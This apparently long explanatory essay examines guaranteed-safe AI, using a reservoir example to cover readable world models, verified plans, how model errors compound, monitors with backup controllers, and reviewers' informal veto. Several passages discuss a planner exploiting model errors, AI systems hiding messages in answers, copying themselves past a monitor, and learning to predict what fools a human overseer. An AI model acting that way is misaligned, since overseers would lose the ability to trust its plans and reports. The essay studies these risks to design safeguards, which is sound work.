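People could also have the planner pursue many different goals within the same specification and show them the best plan for each. If the goal were electricity revenue, the planner would immediately show them the evening release. Someone who camps by the river would object, but an approver who had never heard of the campsite might think it was a clever way to sell electricity.

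## Can people understand a world model large enough to be useful?

A group of people can understand a much larger world model than any one of them, because each expert can read one part and rely on the others for the rest. But groups are more likely to miss how the parts affect each other. AI systems can already write world models as ordinary computer code, and their models of simple board games are often completely correct. But the model of one old video game was more than 4,000 lines long and still got something wrong in most frames. None of these experiments measured whether people understood the models.

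### Understanding a model the way people understand science

In the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, davidad asks that a group of people understand the world model the way people understand existing science. No one person has to understand all of it. Probably nobody could explain a weather forecast from the behaviour of water molecules to the code on the forecasting computer, but meteorologists as a group understand forecasts because someone can explain each part, check it and answer questions about it.

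A comment on davidad's post summarises part of the plan using the example of an AI system that has to put two strawberries on a plate. The world model would have many levels, from quantum chemistry at the bottom to strawberries and plates at the top, and building it would take a "herculean effort". Few people would be able to review both the top and bottom levels.

Suppose the reservoir model grows to cover the whole valley. A meteorologist reads the part about storms, a hydrologist the part about how rain turns into river flow, an engineer the part about the gates, and someone from the town the part about where people live and camp. The engineer can't judge the storm model, so they defer to the meteorologist. davidad's version-control system would record who deferred to whom. If ten people deferred to the meteorologist, anyone counting the storm model's eleven approvals could then see that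 only one came from someone who had read it.

Once the group has approved the model, it mostly reviews small changes. An AI modeller might propose raising the highest storm probability from 15% to 18% because of new rainfall data. The meteorologist can easily check this by reading one line and looking at the data. But the hydrologist may have assumed that the ground dries out between storms, which was reasonable when storms were rarer. Because the change doesn't touch the hydrologist's part of the model, the group may not think to ask whether that assumption still holds.

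davidad called this hypothesis more speculative than the idea of separating the world model from the planner, which already has a successful example. MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a model it has learned, does very well, but its developers did not train the model to be readable. He still thought a readable world model was much more plausible than getting a trained policy to reveal what it knows.

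### Interactions that nobody has read

Suppose the meteorologist correctly estimates a 15% chance of a storm each day, and the engineer correctly estimates a 1% chance that the gates jam. The model treats storms and jams as independent, so it puts the chance of both on the same day at 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.15%. But the gates run on electricity and jam only when a storm brings down the power line, so the true chance of both is 1%, almost seven times as high. The mistake is in the assumption that connects the two parts, and no one may have been assigned to check it.

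People can't check every combination of a world model's parts. A model with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these don't matter, but someone has to work out which ones do.

Tests of the whole model can find some of these mistakes without anyone reading both parts. If the gates have jammed three times, always in a storm, the assumption that jams and storms are independent looks doubtful. But at a rate of 1% a day, it takes about 300 days to observe three jams, and for rarer failures there may be no records. davidad's modellers, which would show people surprising trajectories that the model allows, are less useful here. The faulty model already allows a storm and a jam on the same day but makes the combination too unlikely, which nobody can see from a single trajectory.

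### Writing a model that people can read

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having large language models write world models as probabilistic programs, which are computer programs that contain random choices. Running such a program many times shows how likely each result is. One day at the reservoir might look like this:

```
storm = chance(p)            # p is between 0.05 and 0.15
rise  = 2 if storm else 1    # metres
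level = level + rise - release
```

Most programmers could read this at once, and a hydrologist could probably learn to. People already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, epidemics and particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people will always be able to do this for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the economy or sensitive ecosystems, so AI would have to do most of the writing. They expect the resulting models to be fairly readable by default if the language models that write them learned from human-written code. They see predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges.

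They also suggest favouring models that an AI system can translate into ordinary language and back with little error. This would rule out some unreadable models, but the translation could still be wrong. If the same AI system translates in both directions, it could use "storm" for any day with more than 5 mm of rain and recover the original program perfectly, even though a reader would take "storm" to mean something quite different.

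Diagrams can help reviewers understand how the parts of a model interact. In a stock-and-flow diagram of the reservoir, a box stands for the stored water, and arrows show rain flowing in and the daily release flowing out. A second diagram describes the river below the dam. If the two are joined at the release, the reservoir can affect the river only through that arrow. CatColab, a modelling tool from the Topos Institute, lets people build and share such models. In a model of 100 parts where each part connects to four others, reviewers have 200 connections to check instead of 4,950 pairs. A diagram also makes it easier to notice a missing arrow, such as one from storms to the gates' power supply, although the reader still has to know that storms bring down power lines.

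Ammann's programme is trying to use diagrams as a common foundation. Circuits, Petri nets (diagrams of processes that share resources) and many other kinds of model are all diagrams in the sense of category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how things fit together. People could then combine models from different fields without rewriting them all in one language. When two people's changes conflict, the software should show which constraint the combination violates, not just which lines of text differ.

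Ammann wants to store models in a form designed for machines, because she expects a time when "the heaviest users are AI agents rather than humans". Some of the models and proofs could be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. People would then read the model mostly through tools that show them selected parts, so their understanding of it would depend heavily on those tools.

### World models that AI systems have written

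Researchers have tested AI-written world models mostly on games, where they can compare the model with the real rules. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) used GPT-4 to write Python models of grid puzzles. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to model ten board and card games, including four the researchers had invented. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) modeled the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions.

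| Work | What the AI system had to start with | How well its models did |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Named objects and their positions, and a goal in words | After 50 moves of the puzzle Sokoban, good enough to solve levels with more boxes |
| Lehrach and colleagues | Written rules and five recorded games | Correct for all five games without hidden information; 98–100% accurate on four of the five with hidden cards or other secrets, and 75–79% on gin rummy |
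| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | Objects with positions and speeds, and under 1,000 frames of play | In Montezuma's Revenge, the whole next frame right 31% of the time |
| Rodionov | Only what appeared on the screen | Good enough for GPT-5.5 to complete 15 of the 25 games, and GPT-5.4 to complete 8 |

Gin rummy was hard, probably because its scoring has several stages, each with its own rules. The AI system used all 500 of its attempts to improve the model and still didn't get the recorded games right. Many real procedures, such as tax assessments or hospital admissions, have more stages than gin rummy.

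The models vary widely in size. Tang and colleagues got working programs of more than 150 lines, which one person can read in an afternoon. The PoE-World model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, which would take a careful reader about 67 hours at a minute a line. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues tried the WorldCoder method on the same game, it produced fewer than 100 lines and got only 10% of frames right. The resulting model let the player fly around the map and sometimes included bullets that don't exist in the game.

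PoE-World copes with a long model by dividing it into hundreds of small programs, or "experts". One of them might state that a player who touches a skull dies. The system multiplies the experts' predictions together, giving each expert i a weight θᵢ:

P(next frame) ∝ P₁(next frame)^θ₁ × P₂(next frame)^θ₂ × …

Each expert is easy to read, but their combined prediction can still surprise someone who has read them all. Suppose two experts predict tomorrow's weather at the reservoir. One uses the season and gives a 10% chance of a storm, and the other uses air pressure and gives 20%. Reviewers find both reasonable. With both weights set to 1, the combined chance of a storm is:

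(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

The combined chance of 2.7% is far below what either expert predicts. If the water starts the week at 8 m, a plan to release 1 m a day breaks the 1% limit on overflow when the daily chance of a storm is 10% or 20%, but passes when it is 2.7%. With both weights set to 0.5, the combined chance would be about 14% and the plan would fail. PoE-World fits its weights to data, which would correct the problem if the data included enough storms. Reviewers would still have to judge both the experts and the weights, and the weights come with no explanation.

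Accuracy tests can also miss errors about rare events. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had AI models write code for a small board game but left out a tiebreak rule. The rule decided only 2.5% of games between random players, so a test on 40 such games would have a 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 36% chance of missing it, and a world model without the rule could get a perfect score. But the rule decided about half of the games between competent players, and a planner using the incomplete world model won only 40% of them, compared with about 50% for a planner with the right rules.

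More data didn't fix this. The AI models reliably wrote down rules they had been told, but Aguilar Martín never saw them work out the missing rule from examples, even from games where it mattered. Someone who knew the game could have read the code and noticed that it had no tiebreak. This is probably the best argument for having people read world models, since experts often know about rare events that the data doesn't contain.

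Whether people would notice is an open question. Tang and colleagues call their Sokoban code "human-understandable" and argue that people designed programming languages to be readable. Two surveys, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), also list being easy to inspect or interpret as a strength of world models written as code. This is plausible, but the experiments measured predictions and play, not whether people could understand the code. A test with human readers would be simple to run. Researchers could show people the code and a game position, ask what happens next, and then have them identify a rule that someone had removed.

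Developers may also have to ask for readable models, because capable AI systems don't always need them. A follow-up study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), compared agents that had to maintain a model of the game in code with agents that could describe it in ordinary language and write small scripts when useful. With GPT-5.5, the ordinary-language agents did better than those that only had to keep a model in code. Agents that also had to simplify their code and check it against everything they had seen did best throughout, but used far more resources. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, both the ordinary-language agents and the ones that checked their code completed every level. The games were already public when that model came out, so this result may not carry over to new games.

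A model's purpose can also affect what it contains. When several models fit the data, WorldCoder prefers one in which the agent can reach its goal. This is a sensible way to explore a puzzle, because the agent can learn from its mistakes. A safety model needs the opposite preference, since people want to know how a plan could go wrong before anyone carries it out. Reviewers should therefore ask what the AI system was trying to achieve when it wrote the model.

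### Concepts that people and AI systems don't share

A specification can mention only what the world model represents. If no variable in the reservoir model stands for people on the riverbank, nobody can write a rule about them. Even if there is such a variable, whoever writes the rule needs to know which one it is, and this is difficult if an AI system has learned its own concepts.

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, in which an AI system may detect camera tampering that people can't see, is partly a problem of concepts. In their 2021 report on it, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond. The system represents the world in its own internal terms, which may not divide it into diamonds, thieves and cameras. Developers could train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding answers that people think are right. It might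 learn to translate its internal terms into human ones, or to predict what a person watching the camera would say. Both methods earn the same reward whenever people know the answer, and their answers differ only when the camera fools people.

John Wentworth's "The Pointers Problem" (2020) argues that better predictions don't solve this because the things people value are variables in their own models of the world, not sensor readings. People want the campers below the dam to be safe, and "camper" and "safe" are concepts in people's models of the riverbank. An AI system could predict every gauge reading and camera image in the valley more accurately than any person, even if nothing in its model corresponded to either concept.

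davidad hoped to avoid the problem by building the shared concepts first. His modellers would start from human ideas and gradually extend a formal vocabulary that people could follow and that also predicted well. Nobody would have to extract concepts from a finished neural network. He noted that the research overlaps, because someone still has to find the gaps between human concepts and the ones machines learn. Suppose a neural network predicts floods better than hydrologists do by tracking a quantity that nobody has a name for. People can leave it out and accept worse predictions, include it as an unexplained number, or study it until they understand it, as physicists once did with entropy. The last option is best but might take years.

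The game experiments mostly avoided this difficulty because people supplied the concepts. Tang and colleagues gave their system named objects, such as "door", and each door had a field showing whether it was locked. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used software that finds the objects in each Atari frame. They had to adjust it by hand for every game, which is partly why they tested only two. The high accuracy figures for board games likewise come from systems that had written rules.

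ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because its agents have to find the concepts themselves. Rodionov cites an analysis of 160 attempts by two other AI agents. In some attempts, the agent noticed an action's local effect but never worked out the general rule, and in some it borrowed an unsuitable idea from a game it knew. Human reviewers may miss the second mistake. A model that calls an object a "key" and treats it as one is easy to read, but the familiar word may stop people from asking whether the object opens anything.

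### When a readable model predicts less well

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that in some cases there may be a "fundamental trade-off" between a model's readability and its accuracy, especially for human behaviour, because a highly accurate model of people would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They also note that a more abstract model can make specifications easier to write and plans easier to verify, but may predict less accurately.

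In Montezuma's Revenge, the short model got 10% of frames right and the long one 31%. But a shorter model isn't always worse. Rodionov told some agents to replace special cases in their code with general rules, and they scored higher in three of four comparisons with agents that only had to write code. The exception was the weakest combination of model and effort. This fits the history of science, where a simple law has often replaced a long list of observations, though people's behaviour is harder to summarise this way than the motion of planets or falling objects.

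Dalrymple and colleagues reply by treating people like the other road users in the self-driving example. They list what each person might do instead of predicting it, which they call nondeterminism. If there are ten campers by the river, and each may stay in their tent, walk along the bank, wade, swim or leave, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. The verifier has to cover all of them, but a reviewer only has to read the five options and ask whether any are missing.

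Results from PoE-World suggest that rough models of this kind can still be useful. Its model of Montezuma's Revenge is deliberately vague in places, predicting only that a player will move downwards at the end of a jump, for example, and not exactly how the jump ends. The system also adds hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. These raised accuracy only from 30% to 31%, but a planner succeeded in five of nine attempts with them and two of nine without them. Nine attempts are very few, and the planner was used to finish a task, not to prove that a plan was safe. Still, a model that leaves some details open while ruling out impossible outcomes is close to what nondeterminism requires.

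People can also use different methods for different parts of a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues would model an AI system's sensors much more rigorously than its social surroundings. In the reservoir example, the model could use precise equations for the gates and the water, and a list of possibilities for the campers.

Dalrymple and colleagues address the objection that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. They argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This seems right, but it doesn't show that people could understand the model, which might exist only inside the AI system, in concepts that people don't share.

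Nondeterminism also works poorly when a plan depends on what people do. Suppose the AI system has to tell the dam's operators to open the gates. If the model allows the operators to ignore every message, no plan can pass, because the water might rise all week with the gates shut. Reviewers would have to rule this out, perhaps by assuming that operators act on an urgent message within an hour. That is again a prediction about human behaviour, but a simple one that the operators could test with a drill. An AI system that worked by persuading voters or running a company would need many more such assumptions, and few would be as easy to test.

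## What does a verified plan guarantee if the world model is wrong?

A certificate shows that a plan is safe in the world model. The plan is safe in the real world if the model is right about everything that matters to safety, but no proof can establish that the model is right. People can estimate how often the model will fail, make it allow for more possibilities, or have a monitor switch to a backup when measurements contradict it. These measures help, but they all depend on evidence about the world, which may be wrong.

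In the reservoir example, the plan to release 1 m of water a day passes if the week begins at 6 m, because the chance of an overflow is then at most 0.12%. Suppose the gauge reads 10 cm too low and the water is really at 6.1 m. An overflow then takes four storms instead of five, and its chance could be as high as 1.2%, ten times the calculated bound and above the 1% limit. The certificate is still valid, because the 0.12% bound is correct for a starting level of 6 m.

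### What a proof of correctness leaves out

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. People at an informal conference decided that an attack was implausible, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) used this case to explain what program verification can't do. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Programmers write the program and the specification in terms of the same model, so Smith preferred to call the result "relative consistency". The warning system's designers had not thought of the moon, and he saw no reason to believe a proof would have made them think of it.

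Smith described the model as sitting between the computer and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but he knew of no theory of how a model relates to the world. Simulations don't fill this gap, because they run inside the model too.

Smith didn't think more careful designers could remove the problem, because a model has to leave things out to be usable. Some traffic lights, for example, change when a detector under the road senses a vehicle's metal, and bicycles often contain too little to trigger it. But he expected models to do better with warehouse stock or the flight paths of airliners than with negotiations between people.

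Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988), arguing that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which have physical effects when they run on a machine. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing what programs will do was "not even a theoretical possibility". Verification researchers objected that they had never promised an absolute guarantee about programs running on real hardware. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025) finds the argument baffling, given how well mathematics describes the physical world.

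Fetzer's conclusion is true, but it doesn't show that proofs about models are useless. Engineers can't prove that a real beam matches the one in their equations either. Yet Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. For AI plans, the useful question is how often the model will be wrong and what happens when it is.

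### How small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate this in a footnote. Suppose a plan runs for n steps, and that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. It is then right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, at the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on:

P(the model is right for all n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

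If the model is right throughout, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in the world too. The plan is therefore safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The true probability may be higher, because some errors do no harm.

| Daily chance that the model is wrong (ε) | Lower limit for a week | Lower limit for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.932 | 0.026 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.694 |
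| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.964 |

The reservoir plan has some risk of overflow even in the model, and the risk from errors in the model has to be added to it. With ε = 0.001, the chance of an overflow during the week is at most about 0.12% + 0.70% = 0.82%. The plan still meets the 1% limit, but most of the possible risk now comes from errors in the model, which the certificate doesn't cover.

Over longer periods, the model has to be extremely reliable. For the lower limit to reach 99% over a year, ε can be at most about 1 in 36,000 per day. If records show no errors in n days, we can be 95% confident that the daily error rate is below about 3/n. Supporting that value of ε would therefore take about 109,000 days of error-free records, or roughly 300 years.

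One response is to verify each plan for only a short period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the system could shut down or switch to a safe mode unless a new plan passes verification before the current one expires. But issuing a new certificate every week doesn't by itself raise the probability for the whole year, since 0.993 per week still compounds to about 0.69 over 52 weeks. Weekly certificates help only if people use each week's measurements to correct the model or stop the system.

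### When the planner finds the errors

The calculation also assumes that ε stays the same whatever the planner does. Suppose the model treats the flow of water as proportional to how wide the gates are open, but the real gates shake and stick when more than 90% open. The operators have opened them that far on about one day in a thousand, so ε estimated from past records would be 0.001. A planner that earns more by releasing water quickly when electricity is expensive might open them to 95% every day. The model would then be wrong every day, and the lower limit for the week would fall from 0.993 to zero.

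The bound requires a value of ε that holds for the plan the planner chooses. A planner that searches hard can exploit an error in the model, just as it can exploit a gap in the specification, so records can give a misleadingly low value for ε.

The world may also change in response to an AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that powerful AI will create new situations. They give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely in tests. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the safety record from the tests would then no longer apply.

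People could require the planner to stay in conditions where they have good evidence that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar restriction for models based on the laws of physics. The specification would forbid the system from going beyond the range in which those laws are known to be accurate. For the reservoir, the specification could forbid opening the gates more than 90%. As with conservative specifications, this works only if people know which quantities to limit.

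Ammann suggests another restriction in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). If a task has exactly one correct answer, and the AI system must prove that its answer is the only one, the system can only give that answer or none. She proposes this mainly to stop an AI system from hiding messages or harmful effects in its answers. It should also make model errors harder to exploit, because the planner can't search through many plans that pass verification for one that relies on an error. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable solution, so she would also consider a looser version that limits how much choice the system has.

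### Failures outside the proof

A proof may cover only a small part of a mission, as it did when the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) reports that engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the code would not make the landing software fail. They had no guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the failure risk to software. If proofs had removed all of that risk and nothing else, the failure rate would have fallen from about 50% to about 40%.

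Attackers can also take advantage of behaviour that a proof's model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. On some memory chips, for example, a program that repeatedly reads the same row can change data in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes data changes only when a program writes to it doesn't cover this.

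Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, have proposed extending the proofs to the hardware. Engineers would start with simple sensors, memory and processors that come with physics-based proofs, including a proof that the device will reveal any tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems. This would let people prove some of what they now assume, which would probably be an improvement, but they would still have to assume some things without proof.

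Some failures come from the specification, like the swapped fields in Philipp's verified security software in 2026. The blogger egdaylight quotes the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson as writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, better proofs about code would prevent few accidents unless people also got better at deciding what the code should do.

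Verification can still make software much safer. Ammann points to the seL4 microkernel and to a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which she says showed that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs. In software, at least, people wrote the instructions and can read all of them.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

Dickson doubts that the approach will work beyond software any time soon. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of how AI systems behave in the physical world, and only for short periods. Makers of autonomous vehicles have spent millions of dollars on safety and use formal verification, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson argues that such proofs would be so valuable commercially that they would already exist if they were practical.

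Dickson also reads the proposals as promising a failure rate of 0%. In a comment, Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper makes no such promise, because a specification can include the probability of harm. This is correct, and the reservoir's 1% limit is an example. But it doesn't answer the rest of Dickson's argument, since a plan that meets the 1% limit in the model can still exceed it in reality if the model is wrong.

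Ammann's main reply is that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model is sound if whatever really happens is among the possibilities it allows. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" is less exact than a forecast of 31 degrees, but it is more likely to be true and may be all that safety requires. A plan that is safe under every possibility a sound model allows is also safe in the world.

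This also answers part of Dickson's argument that people would need impossibly detailed data about the starting conditions. He notes that researchers at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping one-millionth of a human brain. A model that allows a range of starting conditions needs much less data. The reservoir model could allow any starting water level between 5.9 m and 6.1 m, which would cover the faulty gauge. The verifier would then reject the 1 m schedule because its worst-case risk is 1.2%, and the planner would have to release a little more water.

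The disagreement is clearest in biology. Dickson says that predicting how a new virus will affect people would require simulating a whole body over several years. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, whereas in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann replies that people could settle for showing that a virus can't infect anyone. A program would check every pairing of a protein the virus makes with a protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether the pair could help the virus enter the cell. It would reject any virus that might get in, including some that doctors could use for gene therapy.

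Her version needs far less computation, but someone still has to know all the relevant proteins and how they interact. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson also points out that a DNA sequence can do harm without being part of a virus, for example if someone inserts it directly into a cell. Ammann's check seems a reasonable goal for one type of threat, but approvers should take its result to mean only that the virus can't enter human cells, not that the DNA is harmless.

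In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued that physicists already have a complete account of the laws behind everyday life, and that engineers' models rest on those laws. Another reader replied that nobody can work out from the basic laws how water freezes under pressure. Engineers use approximations that suit one material or machine, check them by experiment, and add large safety margins for effects they can't model. A third reader thought engineers usually know what each approximation leaves out and can make a more accurate calculation if they need to. Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, a model of a dam would still need measurements of that dam.

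Dickson similarly argues that when a proof describes a particular machine, a buyer can't easily tell whether their own machine matches the one described, because it could have extra wiring or a manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a specific system, and accepts that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### Must the model include every undiscovered flaw?

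One reader of Dickson's essay asked how anyone could prove that a program won't do damage elsewhere on the internet. The program might send ordinary requests to an old version of the database software MySQL, and a particular sequence of them might trigger an undiscovered bug. The reader thought it fairly realistic to prove that a program resists attack, because programmers can describe how it should behave. But proving that it never harms anything else would seem to require a model of every other system, including its undiscovered flaws.

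A world model could be sound without describing the undiscovered bug if it allowed an unverified server to respond to a message in any way. But the verifier would then have to reject any plan that sends a message to such a server if a misbehaving server could cause the forbidden harm, which would rule out many useful plans.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Omohundro said his own aim was to protect infrastructure from attack by AI systems. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people could replace the old database with a version that provably lacks such bugs and would be much easier to model. He expected a difficult transition in which older systems would be exposed to attack. Another reader objected that a hostile AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

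People are harder to replace with a verified version. A reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology that still ruled anything out. Ammann says the approach isn't suited to chatbots, or to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. Her position is closer to Dickson's than the title of her post suggests. It also covers a narrower range of uses than the 2024 paper, whose examples include household robots, medical advice and stabilising the climate.

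Critics and defenders agree that AI will help with proofs, and Philipp's project suggests they were right. They disagree about how soon it will help with writing world models. Dickson expects AI to make a major difference to that work only once it is far more capable than people, which he thinks would be too late. Ammann thinks AI assistants like those programmers already use could help experts write models much sooner.

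Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because an engineer who sees "the water begins at 6 m" in the model can install a second gauge. But the model lists only the assumptions its builders knew they were making. At Thule, for example, nobody had written down the assumption that the moon would not rise.

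### Using several models

People can keep several world models instead of choosing one, give each a probability based on the evidence, and update the probabilities as more data comes in. This is Bayesian inference, and Yoshua Bengio's 2024 proposal for a "cautious scientist AI" builds on it. A neural network would learn to produce theories of the world in proportion to how probable the data makes them. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as a way to deal with machine learning models often being confidently wrong in new situations.

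Suppose there are two theories about storms at the reservoir. Theory A puts the daily chance at 10% and has a probability of 90%. Theory B puts it at 30% and has a probability of 10%. For the 1 m schedule starting at 6 m, the chance of an overflow is about 0.02% under A and 2.9% under B. The weighted average is:

0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.029 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

The plan passes on average. A more cautious rule would require it to be safe under every theory still plausible, and the plan would then fail because of theory B. The cautious rule gives a stronger guarantee, because if either theory is right, the true risk is at most 2.9%. The 0.3% average is reliable only if the probabilities given to the theories are reliable.

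Now suppose a week has four storms. This is more likely under B (9.7%) than under A (0.26%), so the probability of B rises from 10% to about 81%. The average risk for another week that begins at 6 m is now about 2.3%, and the plan fails under both rules. It would still pass under a fixed model with a 10% chance of storms.

These calculations are usually impossible to do exactly for large models, so computers have to approximate them. Ammann notes that an approximation can miss an important theory entirely. Longer computation makes this less likely, but nobody can be sure at any given moment that it hasn't happened. More computation also can't help if the right theory isn't among the candidates. Both theories here assume that a storm adds 2 m of water, so reweighting them can't reveal the risk from a storm that adds 4 m.

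### Monitoring the system and switching to a backup

The proposals therefore include a monitor, which compares what happens with what the model allows and hands control to a simpler, trusted system if they don't match. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called this an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The remark is fair if "guarantee" means a guarantee about the world, but a certificate doesn't provide one, so it makes sense to keep checking whether the model is right.

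A monitor can detect some errors in the model much sooner than others. If the water rises by 2.5 m in a day, the monitor detects the error at once, because the model allows a rise of at most 2 m. An error in how often storms happen takes longer to detect. Suppose the true daily chance of a storm is 30%, twice the highest value the model allows, and the monitor raises an alarm after four storms in a week. That happens in about 13% of weeks, so the alarm would take around eight weeks on average. In each of those weeks, the chance of an overflow from 6 m would be 2.9% instead of 0.12%.

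The monitor can avoid relying on the storm probability. Ammann describes a design, the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller may keep running only while a simple backup could still bring the system to safety. The monitor only has to check a short way ahead, and nobody has to verify that everything the advanced controller might do is safe.

For the reservoir, suppose the backup opens the gates fully. This takes a day, during which no water leaves, and then 3 m leaves every day. Each morning, the monitor works out the worst case:

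1. The AI controller runs for one more day and releases 1 m. A storm adds 2 m, so the water rises by 1 m.
2. The backup takes over the next morning. Another storm adds 2 m while the gates are opening.
3. From then on, the water falls by at least 1 m a day, even if there is a storm every day.

The water can rise by at most 3 m before it starts to fall. The monitor therefore lets the AI controller run if the water is at 7 m or below, and otherwise starts the backup. The reservoir will not overflow however often storms come, so it no longer matters whether the 15% ceiling was right.

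The design still depends on the gauge, on the assumption that a storm never adds more than 2 m, and on the gates. If a storm cuts the gates' power supply, the backup will fail when it is needed. A spillway that works without power would be better. Engineers can notice this without understanding the AI controller, but they have to think about what could disable the backup.

A backup also needs a safe state to return to and enough time to reach it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, so its backup has to be able to bring the car to a safe state. Ammann wants guaranteed safe AI to handle systems that might copy themselves onto other computers. If a monitor detects the copying only after it has happened, switching to the backup won't remove the copy.

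## What is lost when nobody can reject a plan on informal grounds?

People who approve only a world model and a safety specification give up the informal veto, a reviewer's power to reject a plan for a reason that no written rule states. A good reviewer can use this power to stop harms that nobody thought to forbid. But reviewers often approve things out of habit and miss many problems they should catch, so the loss may be smaller than it seems. The loss matters most when a plan could do severe or permanent harm and a reviewer could have understood the plan. People can keep part of the veto without reading every plan.

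### What a veto does

Suppose an engineer at the reservoir reads the plan for the evening release, which meets the specification but would flood the campsite. She often walks along the river and knows that people camp there, so she rejects the plan.

Her veto prevents a harm that no rule mentioned. It also shows that the specification needs a limit on how fast the river rises, which will affect every later plan. Her power to veto makes her answerable, because if she had approved the plan and someone had drowned, investigators could have asked what she saw and why she approved it. Other people can also contest her decision. The company that sells the dam's electricity could ask for her reasons and appeal, and the campers could have done the same if she had approved the plan.

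An official can prevent the harm and find the gap in the specification only if she understands the plan. If she signs it without reading it, she is still answerable for it, and people can still appeal against the decision. An organisation can therefore lose the protection of an informed review while still getting every plan signed, and outsiders may not notice.

Without a veto, the people who approved the 10 m mark and the 1% limit are accountable for those two numbers, but no person decided on the evening release. If the release drowns a camper, the approvers can say they never saw the plan, the programmers can say the verifier worked correctly, and the AI system can't be held accountable.

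### How well do reviewers use it?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. All of them relied on people to guard against the algorithm's mistakes. Twenty restricted decisions made by a machine alone, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 asked for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that most research gives little reason to expect any of these approaches to work.

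People tend to defer to automated systems, which is called automation bias. They fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In London, police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In the experiments that Green cites, explaining an algorithm's advice didn't help people use it better and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more.

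A high rate of rejections doesn't show that a veto is protecting anyone. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

Some of the evidence is more favourable to human review. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, which algorithms often make more accurately than people do. An engineer who knows about a campsite missing from the model is better placed than a judge trying to outguess a risk score. But people tend to give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises. If the first line of the plan reads "overflow risk: 0.12%", the engineer may think mainly about overflow.

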